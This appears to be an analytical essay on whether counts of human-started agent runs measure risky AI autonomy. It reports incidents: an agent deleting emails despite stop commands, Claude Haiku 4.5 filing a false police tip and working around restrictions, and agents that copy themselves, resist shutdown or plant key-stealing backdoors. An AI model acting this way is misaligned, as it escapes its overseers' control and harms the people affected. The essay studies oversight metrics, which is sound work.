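In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted emails from the real inbox of Summer Yue, who worked on AI safety at Meta. Yue had told it to "confirm before acting", according to Yan, who cites a report in Fast Company. Wang and colleagues, who include the case in their data, describe a mass deletion that continued despite repeated stop commands.

Yue had clearly ruled out any deletion she hadn't confirmed. But her instruction was only text in a conversation, which doesn't block a deletion the way a permission check in the software can. An agent can also lose track of an instruction. One of the pressures in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark is so much ordinary material that an early detail about the limits drops out of the agent's working text. A full inbox could easily have that effect, though other explanations are possible.

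Yue gave the agent the job, so a count that traces work back to her request would record every deletion as human-started. Her attempts to stop the agent would make it look more closely supervised. Suppose the agent deleted 200 emails after one prompt, and she sent three messages telling it to stop. If the log counts those messages as prompts, the number of actions per prompt falls from 200 to 50. The autonomy index of AlShikh and colleagues falls from 1.0 to 0.985. Both numbers would be the same if the agent had obeyed her third message immediately after the 200th deletion. A language model checking the transcript for safeguards might also count the instruction "confirm before acting" as a safeguard.

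### The tip about an unsolved murder

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that Anthropic had assigned the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The company notified the police on October 7, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Anthropic published its own report on October 9.

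Anthropic set the task, so the traced-origin rule counts the submission as human-started. The nearest-trigger rule does too if a researcher typed the prompt, but not if a test script sent it. If there was one instruction and no further exchange, a classifier would probably label the session "directive". It would presumably also rate the session's autonomy as high, because the model had to make up its own tasks. If nobody stepped in during the run, the autonomy index would be 1.0.

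This case is harder to classify than Yue's. Anthropic had asked the model to invent tasks and carry them out, so filling in a form on a random page was arguably part of the request. Presumably nobody at Anthropic wanted a false tip in a murder case. But nobody could have listed it as a forbidden action without knowing that the police page would come up, so a benchmark that counts only listed actions would have missed it.

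Anderson also describes an incident that is easier to judge, in which Anthropic's model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping first. A general limit, such as never submitting anything to a real website, would have covered this. In its October report, Anthropic said that in most of the incidents it found, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which prevents such submissions without anyone listing them in advance.

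## Whether the measures track the initiative that matters for safety

A company whose agents often acted as Summer Yue's did could still report that people start nearly everything its agents do. Most readers would find that reassuring, probably for reasons like these:

1. The initiative to fear is action towards ends, or by means, that no responsible person chose.
2. When a person starts a run, that person has chosen its ends and means.
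3. The measures record correctly who started what.

If all three premises hold, a high human-started share shows that there is little dangerous initiative.

Even then, the machine-started share only sets an upper limit on dangerous initiative. Under these premises, dangerous initiative occurs only in machine-started runs, but how much of it those runs contain is still unknown. The week of GitHub Copilot data that Liu and colleagues studied had 775 million tool calls. If machines had started only 1% of them, up to 7.75 million could still have involved dangerous initiative.

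### What the first premise covers

A responsible person here means someone who had the authority to order the work and would have to answer for it. An attacker who hides instructions in an email doesn't qualify, so the premise covers prompt injection even though the idea came from outside the agent.

It also covers some of the behaviour that most worries people in AI safety. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that copy themselves, acquire resources beyond their intended scope, or resist shutdown, and attributes this to an objective that the agent conceals and that has diverged from the intended one. An agent could act on such an objective in any run, including one that a person started 30 seconds earlier.

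More ordinary failures fit the premise too. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents involving agents. In 27, the agent left its scope, and in another 25 it acted on the wrong thing, such as the wrong environment, recipient or amount. An agent that deletes the wrong database hasn't shown initiative in the everyday sense, but nobody chose that deletion. To exclude honest mistakes, someone would need to know why the agent acted, which a log of triggers doesn't show.

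The premise leaves out misuse, in which a person chooses a harmful end and the agent serves it. *ANCHOR* (2026) tested agents that work through a computer's command line, using an automated auditor to steer them. For Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3 Flash, between 78% and 83% of the test runs scored above 70 for catastrophic risk, a range meant to indicate potential for mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage. An agent that obeyed such a request from a real person would be doing what that person chose, so a high human-started share can't rule out misuse, nor is that claimed in the argument.

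### Tool AI

The idea that an AI system is safer if it leaves the initiative to people resembles an older proposal called tool AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky criticised the institute, which was concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces tool AI to a discussion he had with Jaan Tallinn in 2011.

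In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure. A tool then explains the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which compares routes and displays the best one. The user can follow that route, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky thought that programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the execution, and that even a very powerful AI would be far safer if it only made suggestions.

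*Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky, describes an AI that someone asks to "prevent human suffering". The AI comes up with two plans. One is to kill everyone, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Anyone would know which to reject. But people also objected in 2012 that the plans of a very capable system might be too complicated for a person to check. If a tool recommends a 4,000-line change to a bank's payment software, the engineer who installs it has chosen the change but may not know about a flaw on line 3,100.

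The human-started share also doesn't measure Karnofsky's distinction, because he asks whether the system carries out the action, while the share depends on what started the run.

| | The system only reports | The system acts |
|---|---|---|
| A person starts it | A map program suggests a route | A coding agent edits files after a prompt |
| A clock starts it | A program lists possible savings every Monday | An hourly check answers emails |

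His argument favours the left-hand column. It gives no reason to prefer the top right to the bottom right, since in both the system acts without a person considering the action first. Someone who cites the case for tool AI in support of a high human-started share has therefore replaced "a person decides whether to carry out the plan" with "a person asked for something at the beginning".

Karnofsky did suggest that people could give a tool more autonomy in collecting data by dropping particular review steps once those steps clearly worked as intended. This is close to what an experienced Claude Code user does by turning on auto-approval. However, Karnofsky had in mind a deliberate, experimental process for one kind of activity, while a user can turn off all the approvals at once.

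### Prompts that leave the means open

The second premise fails in many prompted runs because a person can choose a goal without choosing how the agent pursues it. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* gives the example of a person who asks an agent to "organize my files". The agent might delete files it classifies as duplicates and rebuild the whole folder structure, when the person chose only to have tidier files and never considered those steps.

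The benchmarks in the previous section found such oversteps in up to about a quarter of prompted runs, depending on the agent and the test. Those benchmarks count the runs in which an agent oversteps, while *ANCHOR* scores how far an agent's actions exceed the task description, from 0 to 100, and calls this "execution autonomy". In one test, the auditor asked for a secure money transfer, and the agent built a cryptocurrency transaction system when it could have used an existing service. The researchers gave that run a score of 50 and scored each of the others by comparing it with that run.

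This measure is much closer to the first premise than a count of triggers. Building the cryptocurrency system began with a single request, so all of the work would be logged as started by whoever made that request. But a high score doesn't necessarily mean danger. An agent that writes an unwanted 40-page manual has gone far beyond its task but done little harm. Adding one unwanted recipient to a confidential email barely exceeds the task, yet it could expose private information.

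A defender of the second premise could retreat to a weaker version, that people's choices make unrequested actions rarer in the runs they start. In that case the share would still be informative. Let s be the share of actions in human-started runs, a the rate of unrequested actions in those runs, and b the rate in machine-started runs. Then:

overall rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose the rate is 1% for human-started activity (a) and 3% for the rest (b). Raising the human-started share from 40% to 67% then lowers the overall rate from 2.2% to about 1.7%. If the rates are swapped, the same change raises the overall rate from 1.8% to about 2.3%. If they are equal, the share does not affect the overall rate.

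Either rate could be higher. A prompt is often a new request in casual wording, whereas a scheduled instruction may have run correctly 200 times before. But someone who has just typed a prompt is more likely to be around to answer a question. The tests by Qu and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues began with a user's request, so they can't provide a value for b.

### Machine-started runs that do what someone ordered

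The converse assumption, that the danger lies in work nobody prompted, also fits the evidence poorly. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, Claude scored each of the 998,481 API tool calls from 1 to 10 for both risk and autonomy.

The risk score is 1 if a mistake would have no consequences and 10 if it could cause substantial harm. The autonomy score is low if the agent seems to be following explicit human instructions and high if it seems to be operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged each cluster's scores.

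| Cluster of similar actions | Average autonomy | Average risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a system's health during heartbeats | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending reminders to people in a meeting | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Retrieving medical records for users who request them | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |
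| Adding backdoors that steal API keys, disguised as normal features | 8.0 | 6.0 |

The heartbeat checks have one of the highest autonomy scores and almost the lowest possible risk score. Somebody presumably told the agent to check the system at intervals. An agent working through a fixed list of checks has little to decide, so the high autonomy score may mainly reflect that nobody was present. The medical records and chemicals clusters are riskier, but in both the agent mostly seems to be following instructions.

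Autonomy varied widely across all the clusters, while most risk scores were low. Only a few clusters, including the one with the backdoors, combined high autonomy with high risk. Anthropic believes many of the apparent data thefts were evaluations, and it can't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real.

The scores are meant only for comparison, so a 4.4 isn't four times as risky as a 1.1. The averages can hide rare but serious cases. If 99 of 100 calls in a cluster have a risk score of 1 and the other has a 10, the average is 1.09, which rounds to 1.1, the same as the heartbeat checks. Anthropic also leaves out clusters with too few calls or customers, so an unusual and dangerous use by a single customer wouldn't appear.

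Because Claude scored the calls one at a time, the data can't capture risk that builds up over a run. An agent might read a salary list, open a web form and submit it. The first two actions look harmless when scored separately, and the third might too if the form is ordinary.

People presumably let agents run unattended where a mistake would do little harm, and watch more closely where it would do a lot. Because of this selection effect, the low risk of the heartbeat checks doesn't show that autonomy is harmless. If a hospital let an unattended agent change patients' prescriptions, its actions could score high on both autonomy and risk. The data do show that a high autonomy score is a poor guide to which actions are risky in current use, and that an action can be highly "autonomous" in Anthropic's sense even when somebody told the agent to do exactly that.

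### Orders that outlive the authority behind them

A machine-started run can follow its instructions and still do something no responsible person would now choose. Suppose an office manager tells an agent to send a supplier the week's sales figures every Friday. The firm later drops the supplier, which then starts working for a competitor. Nobody remembers the schedule, so the agent keeps sending the figures.

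In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) generalise this problem to agents whose behaviour depends on information stored from earlier sessions, including schedules, permissions and passwords. A scheduled action that somebody authorised last week may no longer be permitted today, and an access token can remain valid after the consent that justified it has ended. They propose that a stored item should influence an action only if the authority behind it is still current. Of the 435 works they reviewed, only 72 addressed authority, and only 27 included any way of undoing an agent's changes.

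The traced-origin rule counts the Friday emails as human-started for as long as they continue. That is correct about who set them up, but it doesn't show that a person still wants them, because the rule uses only a decision made months ago.

Prompted runs can also rely on outdated authority. Ding and colleagues describe how an agent might gradually come to treat a user's preference for fast checkout as permission to skip confirmation on a purchase. If the user later asks the agent to find a present for a friend, the run has a new prompt and a responsible person, but the agent's decision to buy without asking relies on permission the user never knowingly gave.

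### When the records are wrong

The third premise is the easiest to fix. Some logs record a timer's instruction as a user's message, and published samples, such as the 400,000 sessions in Anthropic's June study, often exclude non-interactive use. Labeling timer instructions separately and including non-interactive use in the samples would solve both problems.

A "user" can also be another AI system. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot consults a second agent with specialised knowledge, which makes the chatbot the second agent's user. If the two agents keep separate logs, the second agent's log may show a request from a user and nothing about the person. Passing an identifier from the first agent to the second would solve this.

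None of these fixes would make the argument sound, because even a perfect record of who started each run would list the cryptocurrency system as human-started.

### Gaps between inputs as exposure

A better defence of the measures doesn't need the second premise. An agent that takes 100 actions between human inputs has more chances to do something unrequested than one that takes 10. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about systems that continue without approval at every stage, which have more opportunities to turn one instruction into a series of consequential actions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* likewise accepts that less oversight leaves agents more room to misread what users intend. On this view, actions per prompt measures exposure to this risk, much as miles driven measures a driver's exposure to accidents.

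Suppose each action has a 0.1% chance of being unrequested. If the system takes n actions before the next input, the chance that at least one is unrequested is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Actions before the next input | Chance of at least one unrequested action | Average number of actions that follow an unrequested one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 4.5 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 49.5 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 499.5 |

Shorter gaps may let a person notice an unrequested action sooner, but they don't make such actions rarer. An agent that takes 1,000 actions will take one unrequested action on average, whether the work has one gap or 100. With gaps of 10 actions, the agent then takes four or five more on average before somebody has an occasion to look. With gaps of 100, it takes about 50 more, and some of those may build on the mistake.

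The calculation assumes that every action is equally likely to be unrequested, however long the run has lasted and whatever came before. Neither assumption is very realistic. An agent that misunderstands the task at the third step may take 40 unrequested actions in a row, so a given average rate could come from a few bad runs among many clean ones. Agents can also lose track of an early instruction as a run grows longer. Later actions would then be riskier, and the rate at the 500th action could be quite different from the rate at the tenth. Zhang and colleagues limited their runs to five minutes and 35 agent turns, and they note that their results may not include failures that emerge over days.

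The calculation also treats all actions as equally serious. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can only use a calculator but runs continuously in the background without supervision. It might take a million actions between inputs and be able to cause harm only by getting a sum wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also says that the effect of autonomy on safety depends on what actions are available and how serious an error would be. An agent that can delete customer records is probably more worrying over ten steps than the calculator agent is over a year.

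The most serious weakness of the defence is that people can send an input without inspecting the agent's work. A developer who types "now do the next one" has ended a gap, whether or not they looked at what the agent did. If a person checks the work properly at only every fifth input, gaps of 10 actions leave 50 actions between inspections, and the chance of at least one unrequested action in that time is 4.9% instead of 1.0%. Even when people in Yan's study had to approve or refuse every action, they allowed 40% of the ones that went beyond the task. People can also inspect the work without sending an input, for example when somebody watches closely for an hour and sees nothing go wrong.

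*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, avoids this confusion by asking who stood between the system's act and the people it harmed. It uses four levels from the OECD, which range from acts that took effect with no person reviewing them or able to stop them, to acts by a person who used the system as a tool. Coders count a person as being in the loop only if that person reviews each individual case, and they never count the person who suffers the harm.

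By this test, a run can be started by a human and still have no human in the loop. In the earlier example, the manager started the run by asking for a report on a client's account, and it ended with an email to the client. If the email contained confidential figures and went out while the manager was in a meeting, nobody stood between the sending and the harm. But the researchers apply the test after something has gone wrong. Using it to estimate exposure would require applying it to a sample of ordinary actions, including harmless ones.

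### Improving the number without improving safety

A company that publishes its human-started share has a reason to raise it, and the easiest ways to do so don't change what its agents do wrong. In the small firm's day of 300 actions, staff prompts and hourly checks each accounted for 120. Suppose five of the actions were unrequested, all in prompted runs.

| Change | Human-started share (nearest-trigger rule) | Unrequested actions |
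|---|---|---|
| None | 120 / 300 = 40% | 5 |
| Drop the hourly checks | 120 / 180 = 67% | 5 |
| Have an employee type the instruction for each hourly check | 240 / 300 = 80% | 5 |
| Add an hourly program that reviews the agent's work and reverses four of the five | 120 / 420 = 29% | 5, of which 4 reversed |

Dropping the checks raises the share from 40% to 67% but leaves all five unrequested actions in place. Their rate per action rises from 1.7% to 2.8% because the firm has removed 120 harmless actions. The firm may also miss an urgent email that a check would have found. Having an employee type the same instruction 24 times raises the share even more but wastes the employee's time.

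The last row poses the biggest problem for using the human-started share as a safety target. A clock starts all 120 of the reviewing program's daily actions, so the share falls to 29%. The firm is safer than before because only one unrequested action remains, but a regulator who rewarded high shares would penalise it.

The firm might drop the checks to save money and then report the higher share in good faith.

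An agent that asks pointless questions can also lower actions per prompt, if the replies count as prompts. Taking away the agent's ability to delete files could reduce actual exposure, yet it might leave all the published figures unchanged.

### Being able to intervene, or granting less autonomy

Anthropic favours giving people the ability to intervene over requiring them to approve every action. In its February study, it recommends that developers build tools that reliably show users what an agent is doing and let them redirect it easily, and that they train models to recognise their own uncertainty. According to the study, how much autonomy an agent exercises depends on the model, the user and the product together, so nobody can fully assess it by testing the model before release.

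This makes sense where mistakes are easy to see and undo, as in much software work, but less where people don't notice a mistake until it has done harm. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions, and a person watching an agent send an email usually can't stop it in time. Whether someone is "in a position to intervene" is also hard to measure. Interruptions show that some users step in, but not how often users should have stepped in and didn't.

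Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, hold that risks to people increase as users give up control. They work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They describe five levels according to how much of a program's course the model controls:

| Level | What the model controls |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course |
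| Router | Which of several set paths the program takes |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what details |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and whether to continue |
| Fully autonomous agent | All of this, and it can write and run new code |

They reviewed research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports for the benefits and risks of agents, and sorted these under 14 values. For several values, such as efficiency and assistance to users, more autonomy brings both benefits and risks. They conclude that more autonomy increases the risks to safety, security and privacy. They find no clear benefit in full autonomy, which they define as the ability to write and run code beyond predefined constraints. They favour systems that leave people some control.

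They base their conclusion on an analysis of what others have written, and don't measure how often agents at each level cause harm. Incident counts are also inconclusive. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* lists 13 incidents without an attacker for 2025 and 77 for January to October 2026, while incidents with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. This could be because people hand over more control and more goes wrong, because far more people use agents, or because reporters and researchers look harder. Only 72 of the 199 incidents caused harm outside tests and demonstrations.

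Coding agents now routinely write and run code, so how many are "fully autonomous" in this sense depends on how well permissions and isolated environments constrain them. The scale doesn't depend on who starts the run. In Mitchell and colleagues' sample code for the highest level, the program takes a user's request, writes code for it and runs that code. If people started every run of such an agent, its human-started share would be 100%.

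The two positions overlap more than their conclusions suggest. Mitchell and colleagues want reliable override systems, and Anthropic accepts that reduced oversight brings new risks. Mitchell and colleagues' main historical example supports either view. In 1980, computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. They hadn't started the alarm or approved it in advance, but they could check it before anyone acted on it.

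They differ on whether people will still be able to intervene as agents get more freedom. Anthropic's approach relies on a working stop button and a user who can see when to press it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent free to write and run its own code could override the controls that people set for it. In a small example of the problem, Yue saw what an agent was doing to her inbox and told it to stop, but it went on deleting. Her case shows that a person can notice a problem, intervene at once and still be too late, though it doesn't show that the agent was resisting her.
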